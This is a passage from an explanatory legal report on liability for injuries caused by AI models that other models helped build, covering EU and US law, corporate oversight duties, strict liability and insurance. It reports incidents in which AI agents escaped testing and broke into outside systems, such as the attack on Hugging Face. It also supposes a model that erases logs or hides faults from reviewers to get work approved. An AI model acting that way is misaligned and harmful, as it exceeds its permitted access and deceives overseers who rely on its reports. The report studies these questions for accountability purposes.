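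The recitals mention machine learning as something that can make proof excessively difficult, and a patient does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits that wording, because it generally forbids states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

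### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Anyone could have discovered model B's fault by asking it about a patient with kidney disease, so the defence would fail even if the developer had used a respected set of medical questions that omitted the subject. A developer that took every customary precaution could therefore defeat a negligence claim but still be liable for a defective product.

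The defence is more plausible when a fault is very hard to find. Suppose model A graded model B's answers during training and accidentally taught it to give bad advice in response to a rare combination of words. The patient's lawyers could argue that a tester might have typed those words. The developer would reply that no one can try every combination. If courts accepted the patient's argument, the defence would almost disappear for AI models, because any fault in a model's behaviour shows up in response to some input. A 2024 article, *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, examines whether the defence suits AI products.

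The defence can also weaken after a product's release. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and the relevant knowledge includes what becomes accessible during that period. If researchers published a way to detect such faults a year after model B's release, a developer still running the model on its own servers might no longer be able to rely on the defence.

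According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. Patients with the same injury from the same undetectable fault could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### Whether model B is a new product

Model B is most likely a new product, because the developer trained it on the filtered data and used model A as a tool, as a carmaker uses a lathe. Model B would be a modified version of model A only if the developer had trained model A further and released the result under a new name.

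Model A's work could also count as a component of model B, since the Directive defines a component broadly as any item, tangible or intangible, that becomes part of a product or connects to it. But the filter never became part of model B, and the pages it kept out are hard to describe as a component. If model A had written a dose-checking program that ran inside the hospital product, that program would clearly be a component.

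As long as one company makes both models, little depends on the classification, because that company is liable in any case. It matters more if another company supplied model A:

| What model A did | Likely legal status | Whom the patient could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered the training data | Tool used to make a new product | Model B's developer; model A's supplier only if model A was itself defective |
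| Wrote code that runs inside the finished product | Component | The maker of the finished product, and the company that counts as the code's manufacturer |
| Became model B after further training | Modified product | The company that retrained it, and sometimes the original developer |

The claim against the supplier of a tool is the least certain, and the developer would be easier to sue. If a faulty lathe produces a weak brake disc, a driver who crashes can argue that the lathe was defective and caused the injury. The patient could make the same argument about model A, and the Directive does not limit claims to people who bought or used the product. But the supplier could answer that its customers know models make mistakes, so no one has a right to expect every filter to be perfect.

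### When another company retrains a model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. A change counts as a substantial modification if product safety rules classify it as one. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
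2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Suppose the software company had retrained model B, which was built for general use, on hospital records to recommend doses. This change would probably meet both conditions if the developer had never assessed such a use. The software company could still avoid liability by proving that the defect related to a part of the product that its changes did not affect. That would be easier to prove for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag than for a neural network, because retraining can adjust values throughout the system.

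The companies could settle much of this argument by asking the original model B the same question. If it also recommends the dangerous dose, the defect existed before the retraining and the developer is liable too. If it gives the right dose, the retraining is the likely cause. The developer may still be liable if it authorised the change, for example by selling a service that lets customers retrain its model, because the change counts as within its control.

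An AI system can also modify itself by continuing to learn. Under the Directive's recitals, this can amount to a substantial modification, and the changed product then counts as a new one. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, learning by a high-risk system is not a substantial modification if the provider planned and assessed the changes in advance. Ampovska (2026), a legal scholar, considers when a hospital becomes the manufacturer of an AI medical device by changing it. A hospital that uses the settings it was given is unlikely to qualify, but one that retrains the device for a new purpose might.

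The AI Act has a separate test for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider, with the legal duties of one, if

*M* > *T* / 3,

where *M* is the computing power used for the modification and *T* the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. A company that does not know *T* and cannot estimate it uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for the rest.

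Retraining usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so few modifiers will reach these thresholds. But a little retraining can make a model much more dangerous, for instance by removing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The software company could therefore be the manufacturer of the retrained model under the Directive while the developer remained its only provider under the AI Act.

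Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that, when a developer retrains its own model, the Commission considers the model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and include all later development. Model B had its own pre-training run, so it would be a new model with its own duties. The AI Act does recognise one link between generations, in a recital that counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data towards the new model's total.

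### Models that never leave the developer

The Product Liability Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. An unsold product comes under the Directive when a business first uses it in the EU.

If the developer ran model A only in California, the patient would have to base the claim on model B, but if engineers in a Dublin office used model A, the patient could argue that model A was a product too. That argument adds little in the data-filter case, but it could be decisive if an internal agent broke into a hospital's systems and switched off a ventilator. No one would have sold the agent, so the injured patient would have to rely on the rule about own use. A company that used the agent only outside the EU could argue that the rule did not apply, even if the hospital was in Paris.

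It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, including for their own use. But it exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system enters service or reaches the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) concludes that internal use brings a system under the Act unless scientific research is its only purpose.

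If the developer's lawyers or personnel staff also used model A, research would not be its only purpose. The exemption would more plausibly cover a model used only to build successors, if developing a commercial product counts as scientific research. That would be odd, because the EU's Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of systemic risk.

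The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are harder to apply to internal use because they depend on placing a model on the market. Recital 97 also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Filtering model B's data, however, was arguably essential to providing it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act. This matters in practice because OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

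### The research exemption and the Commission's inquiries

The attack happened during testing, as did the incidents in which Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies.

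Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

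Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents because the Act's research exemption excludes testing before release. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts raised similar doubts in September, after Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had also accessed real companies' systems during a test.

The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although that limit seems meant for planned trials rather than escapes. The better reply is that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development, as Pistillo points out. This argument works well for a model that the company later released, but less well for a research model that it never meant to release.

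The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that they could begin in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On December 6, the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

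A fine would not compensate anyone. The research exemption would not protect the developer from the patient's claim in the data-filter case, because once the developer has supplied model B in the EU, the Product Liability Directive applies even to defects that arose during research.

People harmed by an AI system during testing may have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped with such claims. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) describe calls to revive it. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code asks providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk within the company.

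### Whether "defect" suits a product that behaves

Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues in *New Defects* (2026) that the idea of a defect fits AI products badly. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents her argument. Courts disagree about which digital technologies are products. For example, the same gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another. When a court does treat software as a product, the usual tests for a defect check for a fixed condition, not for how a product with AI components behaves. The law can use fault-based liability to hold people and companies, but not products, to standards of behaviour.

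A cracked brake disc has a fixed condition that an inspector can compare with the design, but Model B may answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose it recommended a dangerous dose once in 10,000 questions, while doctors working without it made that mistake once in 1,000. An injured patient would say that the product had failed. The developer would argue that it was ten times safer than the alternative and that no one has a right to expect perfection. The developer would be liable for nearly every injury if every wrong answer proved a defect, but might never be liable if only the average mattered.

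Duffourc proposes a uniform way to decide which digital technologies are products, and a new category of "risk management defects" for products that behave. The Product Liability Directive already does part of this, because it treats all software as a product and its recitals make manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour. But it does not settle how often a model may be wrong before it counts as defective, so a standard for behaviour could be useful in Europe too.

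Such a standard could also make it harder for patients to win. If courts judged how well the developer had managed the risk, the claim would resemble one for negligence. The patient might lose if everyone had been careful, and would need to find out how model B was made.

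## Duties of directors, officers and named risk owners

A patient who wants to find out how the developer made model B depends on what people at the company knew or wrote down. In the data-filter case, no one knew that the dosing tables were missing, and it was no one's job to find out. Some lawyers and regulators therefore think someone at the company should have a duty to know what AI systems are changing.

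Such a duty weakens the argument for a responsibility gap, which relies on people's ignorance. An executive whose job was to know what the filters removed could not plead ignorance, just as a night guard who sleeps through a burglary can't, because staying awake was the job. A thorough search that found nothing would still be a good excuse. The duty also eases the problem of many hands, because it settles in advance who must answer if something goes wrong.

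### Delaware's duty of oversight

Almost all the companies closest to recursive self-improvement are Delaware corporations, according to *The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 article from Stanford Law School. Delaware law therefore governs the duties their directors and senior officers owe the company, even if they work in California.

The duty of oversight comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Employees of a healthcare company had allegedly paid doctors illegally for referring patients, and the company paid about $250 million to settle the resulting claims. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. The court approved a modest settlement of their suit, but said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention.

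In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty in two ways:

- **No reporting system.** The directors utterly fail to set up a reasonable way for important risks to reach the board.
- **Ignored warnings.** The directors have such a system but consciously disregard the red flags it raises.

Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. The directors in *Stone* won because their bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though the bank had failed to report suspicious transactions and paid $50 million in penalties. A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

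In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder suit followed three deaths from listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, but shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety is "mission critical" for an ice cream maker.

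After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, shareholders sued the company's directors, alleging that the board had no system for hearing about aircraft safety and then ignored the warning from the first crash. The court let the case proceed in 2021.

In the *McDonald's* case (2023), a Delaware court held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information and must report red flags to the board. A head of research could therefore breach the duty even if the directors had done nothing wrong.

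Directors must make a good-faith effort to supervise the AI systems they rely on, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They do not have to understand how a neural network works. They may trust competent experts, but not blindly. A board that hands oversight to an AI system and never asks whether that is still reasonable may have little protection.

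AI also makes it harder to prove that directors ignored warnings, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) suggests, because it can affect which warnings exist. The summary in the data-filter case did not mention dosing tables. If AI-written summaries left out similar problems at every level up to the board, the directors would have received no warning to consciously ignore. Shareholders would instead have to argue that the reporting system was so poor that it hardly counted as one.

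### Applying the duty to self-improving systems

The Stanford article applies these cases to recursive self-improvement, which it defines by three conditions:

1. The system makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, such as its code or training procedures.
2. Each version is better than the last at making such changes.
3. People have only limited control over whether the changes go ahead.

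This definition is broader than it looks. The article's example, a logistics company's routing agent that rewrites its own scheduling code overnight, might meet all three conditions. That helps to explain why the article treats recursive self-improvement as something companies already deploy, while Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

The data-filter case only partly meets the conditions. Model A's filter made a lasting change to model B, and the engineer's approval was a weak form of human control. But the case doesn't show that model B is better at building models than model A was. The definition would fit better if the developer built several generations this way and each did more of the work of building the next.

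The Stanford article argues that companies choose to make the process impossible to follow, and so rejects the defence that it was too complicated for anyone to follow. Companies switch off tamper-proof logs to make the system run faster, leave out human approval of changes, or let models deploy their own code without a second sign-off. They save money by not monitoring, because monitoring is expensive and qualified people are scarce. The article concludes that the resulting failure is deliberate.

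Companies deliberately save money all the time, however, and courts usually defer to directors' business judgment about which safeguards are worth the cost. A saving is evidence of bad faith only if the directors knew they were giving up the ability to supervise something they had a duty to supervise. The article largely accepts this, since it says that the absence of any one control does not prove a breach.

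A record would support a finding of bad faith if it showed that someone had told the directors that particular design choices would gradually make the system impossible to monitor, and that the directors went ahead without requiring adequate controls. Later red flags could include a report that the system had begun erasing its logs, or that safety measurements had drifted outside their limits.

Suppose the developer's staff warned the board that one AI-written summary in twenty left out something important. If the minutes showed that the directors kept the approval rule without asking for further checks, shareholders would have the beginnings of a case. If the warning reached only the chief technology officer, who never passed it on, the more natural claim under *McDonald's* would be against that officer.

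Under this standard, directors who ignored a clear warning are more exposed to liability than directors who never received one, so executives may prefer not to put warnings in writing. The duty to set up a reporting system is supposed to prevent this, but a board can probably meet that duty with as little as a short quarterly safety report.

Stanford Law School goes beyond that minimum, recommending that management give the board a regularly updated file describing the system's design, logs, approval steps, incident plans and lineage records, which show what models, data, code changes and approvals went into each model. It also recommends that the company's chief lawyer present control of the system as a legal and safety obligation, not as a way to improve efficiency. Directors who received such a file would find it hard to claim later that they had not been informed.

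### Why the duty does little for the patient

No court has applied the duty of oversight to self-improving AI. The *SolarWinds* case shows how hard the first such claim would be to win. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates and used it to enter the networks of its customers, including several federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022 because the complaint did not give specific facts showing bad faith, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal.

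Delaware judges have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for failing to keep the company within the law than for misjudging a business risk. Hacking is a crime, so an agent that breaks into other companies' computers would make a better test case than a faulty filter. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, shareholders of a company in OpenAI's position would want to know whether anyone had told the directors about the earlier compromise alleged in LASST's complaint. The developer in the data-filter case broke no obvious law by letting engineers rely on summaries. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risk, and shareholders could cite that legal duty.

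Directors and officers owe this duty to the company, which is a more basic problem for an injured outsider. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Suppose the developer paid the patient $5 million for negligence, and shareholders then proved that the directors had acted in bad faith. The directors might have to repay the $5 million to the developer, but the patient would receive nothing more. If the patient's own claim had failed, the company would have lost little, so shareholders would have little reason to sue.

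The patient could still benefit indirectly. Shareholders can often inspect board records before they sue, and their lawsuit might reveal a warning that the patient's lawyers could use to prove negligence. The threat of personal liability may also make directors ask better questions, although insurance reduces that threat for many of them.

### Four roles under the European Code of Practice

Delaware law leaves each company to decide who should watch for which risks. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. A provider that signs it accepts Commitment 8, which divides responsibility for systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) into four roles. The table follows the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and applies each role to the data-filter case.

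| Role | Duty | Usual holder | In the data-filter case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent body | The board's risk committee, which should ask how much AI-built work people really check |
| Ownership | Manage the risk and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | The head of research and the managers who wrote the approval rules |
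| Support and monitoring | Help to manage the risk, monitor how well that works and carry out risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | The chief risk officer, who should compare a sample of summaries with the actual filters |
| Assurance | Report to the board on whether the whole arrangement is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Internal audit, which should check whether engineers' approvals catch faults |

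The engineer whose name was on the approval holds none of these roles, so an investigator who began with the table would look first at the people who designed and supervised the approval process.

The Code gives ownership of the risk to the executives whose work creates it. They can change that work, but they also benefit when it goes faster, so the executive who monitors them must not also be in charge of research or products. This separation would achieve little if they all reported to a chief executive who cared only about speed, so the board committee and the auditors need their own sources of information.

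On October 28, 2026, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four roles because they need the most clarification, and it offers a detailed checklist based partly on good practice in other safety-critical industries. The report also covers the resources these roles need, including staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer who could not see the discarded pages, or had no computing power to test model B, would not have the means to carry out their responsibilities.

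A person named as responsible can also become a scapegoat. If the head of research had asked for more reviewers and the chief executive had refused, it would be unfair to blame the head of research for the missing tables. The Code reduces this danger by requiring management bodies to oversee how the company allocates resources, and by asking companies to let staff challenge risk decisions without retaliation.

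Commitment 8 may not cover the patient's injury, since one overdose is not a systemic risk. It applies more clearly to the general practice of letting models build their successors, because the Code raises concerns about automated AI R&D. Even where it applies, it gives the patient no right to compensation, and any fine under the AI Act would fall on the company, not the named executive.

Auditors could test whether people carry out these roles in practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. In the data-filter case, an audit of model B might test its medical advice. An audit of the surrounding systems would check whether the company kept the discarded pages, and a governance audit would examine the rule that let engineers rely on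 summaries.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide governance, and the checks largely excluded internal use of models before release. They also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company audited annually could release three models between audits. More frequent audits would slow development, and giving outside auditors deeper access would increase the risk of leaks.

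### The White House Accord's internal controls

Outside auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted:

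| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

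The companies must hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Holding the board meeting is an aim rather than a requirement.

If the developer in the data-filter case had signed, its internal team would have to monitor both models and the auditor would provide an outside check, but both might overlook the missing tables. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That addresses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but Model A used only the documents the developer gave it.

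The Accord could still have legal effects its signatories did not plan. A board committee that reviews safety is part of the reporting system that *Caremark* requires, and an auditor's critical report would be a red flag. If an auditor told the committee in 2027 that engineers were approving filters they had not read, and the directors did nothing, shareholders would have much better evidence of bad faith than they had in *SolarWinds*.

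## Strict liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds

The duties of directors and officers don't entitle the patient to compensation, and a negligence claim fails if everyone was careful. The European Union already makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without requiring proof of fault. Some lawyers and legislators want developers to pay for certain harms even if no one can identify a defect, and others want a guarantee that there will be money to compensate victims.

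### Why the developer should pay without proof of fault

One argument for strict liability is that the patient would not have to prove that anyone made a careless choice, as a negligence claim requires. That can be hard to prove, because the filter, the approval rule, the sample size and the choice of tests may each look reasonable when a court examines them one at a time. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model bill, calls proof of negligence or defect an impossible burden when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few companies.

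Another argument for strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to consider whether to delegate work to a model at all. Courts in negligence cases look at precautions, such as how many pages the engineer read, and rarely ask whether the developer should have let a model write the filter. Suppose that delegating data preparation to model A saves the developer $30 million and adds $40 million in expected injuries, although every step meets the industry's standards. Under negligence law, the developer keeps the savings and patients bear the injuries. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the injuries, so it would lose $10 million unless it made delegation safer or did less of it. Because the developer chooses how to reduce the risk, judges and regulators don't need to know in advance which precaution would work.

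There is also an argument from fairness. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) distinguishes three grounds for making someone pay: fault, ability to prevent the harm, and benefit from the activity. It suggests that benefit may suit highly autonomous technology best, because the makers may be unable to foresee or prevent some harms. On that ground, the developer should bear the cost when delegation goes wrong, because it saved time and wages by delegating the filter. But the hospital also saved money by buying the product, so benefit alone would make it pay too. The case for singling out the developer is stronger if it also controlled how the model was built.

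Critics usually object that strict liability slows innovation. Dean Ball, writing in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that American law limited liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, and that the software industry developed largely free of such lawsuits. The objection is strongest when an AI product replaces something more dangerous. Suppose doctors' mistakes cause $10 of expected harm per prescription, and a product reduces this to $1. Strict liability would add about $1 to the product's price. If only one injured patient in twenty wins a claim over a doctor's mistake, switching to the product saves the hospital just 50 cents in compensation, so it might keep the more dangerous arrangement. This is a reason to apply the same liability rules to doctors and AI products. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that attacks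 a power grid, where the product does not replace a human activity with the same danger.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, set out the most developed proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He starts from an existing American rule that makes people strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives two conditions for such an activity:

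1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common use.

Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced AI systems can meet both conditions. No one yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so even a careful developer creates a serious risk. Very few companies train them, but more than a billion people use chatbots, so the second condition is met only if the activity in question is building the model, not using it. Courts could accept this argument without new legislation, but they might wait for legislators to act.

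The rule would probably not help the patient in the data-filter case. Strict liability for a dangerous activity covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the driver's employer is not strictly liable merely because of the cargo. An overdose caused by missing dosing tables is similar, because the danger Weil has in mind is that capable systems will act in ways their developers cannot control.

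A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would write a version of the rule into statute. It would make developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. One injured patient falls far below that threshold, but the bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as per event. If the missing tables seriously injured 500 patients in a year, the developer could be strictly liable to them all.

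The bill would also make every frontier developer in a chain of development owe victims the full amount, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. That would help if one company had used another's model to build its own, although a supplier whose model only filtered the data might deny being part of the chain. A successor could also fall outside the bill, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If model A found a way to train model B with far fewer operations, model B might stay under that limit and be just as dangerous.

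Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, would remain strictly liable for five years. Their liability would cover reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use of the model or from models derived from it. They cannot withdraw the weights or monitor the people who use them, so some developers would probably stop publishing. Kahn (2026) warns of this in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, and adds that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for harm a software company causes with model B may prefer to build the hospital product itself.

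A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes holding whoever runs the model liable instead. If Google ran Kimi, a Chinese model with published weights, Google would be liable for what Kimi did. This rule protects open developers, but in the data-filter case it would make a software company or hospital liable even though it never saw the training data. Publishing weights also lets outsiders test a model for faults, and a five-year liability makes no allowance for that benefit. A fair compromise might make the publisher liable only for dangers it could have found before release, although that would bring back some of the dispute about reasonable care.

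### Charging for near misses

Some harms are too large for any liability rule to handle directly. If an AI system killed most of humanity, no one would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear the case. Weil calls such risks uninsurable, and proposes that courts charge developers for them when a smaller accident shows that the larger one could have happened. Developers would pay through punitive damages, which are added to compensation.

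Here is an invented example. A developer's agents have a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million.

The developer will never pay for the catastrophe itself, so the court adds a charge for the catastrophe's expected cost, $100 million, to the damages for the accident. Because the accident happens only one time in ten, the charge has to be $100 million ÷ 0.1, or $1 billion. Adding the $10 million in damages for the accident brings the total to $1.01 billion. The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected payment is $101 million, which equals the total expected harm.

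Weil adds that the charge should be larger when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Otherwise developers could save money by fixing small faults that have nothing to do with the large danger. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss he has in mind. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, describes the data known to have been compromised as fairly benign, mostly answers to a hacking test. Ordinary damages would therefore be modest, but better containment would also have reduced the risk of a much worse escape.

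The data-filter case would probably not justify the extra charge, because a missing table is weak evidence of catastrophic risk. If model A had deliberately left the tables out of its summary to get the filter approved, the same overdose would be evidence of something much more dangerous.

The proposal faces two legal obstacles in the United States. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, whereas Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely permit punitive damages ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. A legislature could remove the first obstacle but not the second. Supporters could argue that the charge puts a price on a risk rather than punishing anyone, but they would have to persuade the Supreme Court.

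The calculation is also only as accurate as the estimate of the catastrophe's probability. If one expert put it at 0.001% and another at 0.1%, the jury would have to choose between charges of $100 million and $10 billion. Even a rough charge might be better than the current situation, in which developers expect to pay nothing for such a catastrophe. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that liability does little to reduce extreme risks because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Weil's mechanism partly answers this objection because it attaches the cost to smaller accidents that managers do expect.

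### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth buying. But the developer has only $2 billion in assets and cannot lose more than that. Its expected liability is therefore 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, and it expects to save $30 million by leaving the precaution out.

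Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the developer in the example already assumes it will lose in court. The largest AI companies could pay $10 billion, but they would face the same temptation if the harm were $1 trillion.

Compulsory insurance can change the result. If the law required $10 billion of cover, an insurer that charged the expected cost would ask for $100 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so the developer would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $100 million. Partial cover could also be enough, because the precaution saves the developer more than it costs once more than $5 billion is at stake. Insurance of just over $3 billion would achieve this if the developer's own $2 billion remained at risk beyond it.

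This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. The table, which leaves out the insurer's overheads and profit, shows what happens if it cannot.

| Arrangement | Cost to the developer without the precaution | Cost with it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $2 billion in assets | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| $10 billion of cover, price depends on the precaution | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
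| $10 billion of cover, same price either way | $100 million | $150 million | No |

In the last row, victims can count on compensation, but the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, when it stood to save $20 million by removing the risk. An insurer would therefore need to inspect how the developer builds its models, including how much of the agents' work people actually check. Developers may not want to give an outsider that much access.

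Insurers may also be unable to price the risk. They set car premiums using records of millions of past accidents, but no one has such records for AI catastrophes. If an insurer's advisers put the chance of the $10 billion loss between 0.1% and 5%, the right premium could be anywhere from $10 million to $500 million. Copies of one model can also fail at the same time, and successors built with the same older model may share its faults. An insurer that covered five developers might then face five large claims in the same month.

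If no insurer will sell the cover, compulsory insurance becomes a ban. Some people would welcome that because they think no one should run a system whose risks are too uncertain to insure. But insurers can refuse for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as a lack of data. The alternatives are to require less cover, which brings back part of the judgment-proof problem, or to have the government insure the rest. Taxpayers would then subsidise dangerous models unless the government charged riskier developers more, which would require the same risk estimates that insurers lack.

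### What nuclear power and vaccines suggest

Nuclear power once faced similar difficulties. Many countries now make the operator of a plant liable for an accident without proof of fault and protect its suppliers from victims' claims, which lawyers call channelling. The United States gets a similar result by making the operator's insurance cover other companies found responsible. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any loss beyond that.

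Channelling would suit AI-built models. The company that trains and releases the successor is the natural equivalent of the operator. The patient would not have to choose whether to sue the developer, the software company or whoever supplied model A, and one insurer could cover a risk that might otherwise need several overlapping policies. However, a hospital with no liability has less reason to test the product, so the developer should be able to recover money from customers that misuse it.

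The cap is harder to defend because it weakens incentives just as a lack of assets does, though it makes the risk easier to insure. A $2 billion cap would leave a much richer developer with the same $20 million of expected liability as in the example above, so the developer would still not buy the precaution. Removing the cap is not enough by itself. Japan's nuclear operators have unlimited liability, but the company that ran the Fukushima plant had to carry only 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation passed 10 trillion yen, and the government had to finance it.

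Pooling gives companies a reason to watch one another, because each pays for the others' accidents. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect plants and share lessons. There are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute more, and they compete partly by keeping their methods secret. Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that collective insurance on the nuclear model may make sense once people understand catastrophic AI risks better.

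Vaccine funds deal with smaller and more frequent injuries. The United States created one in 1986, after lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines. The fund gets its money from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. An official table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination they must appear. Someone whose injury matches the table does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, but in return can rarely sue the manufacturer.

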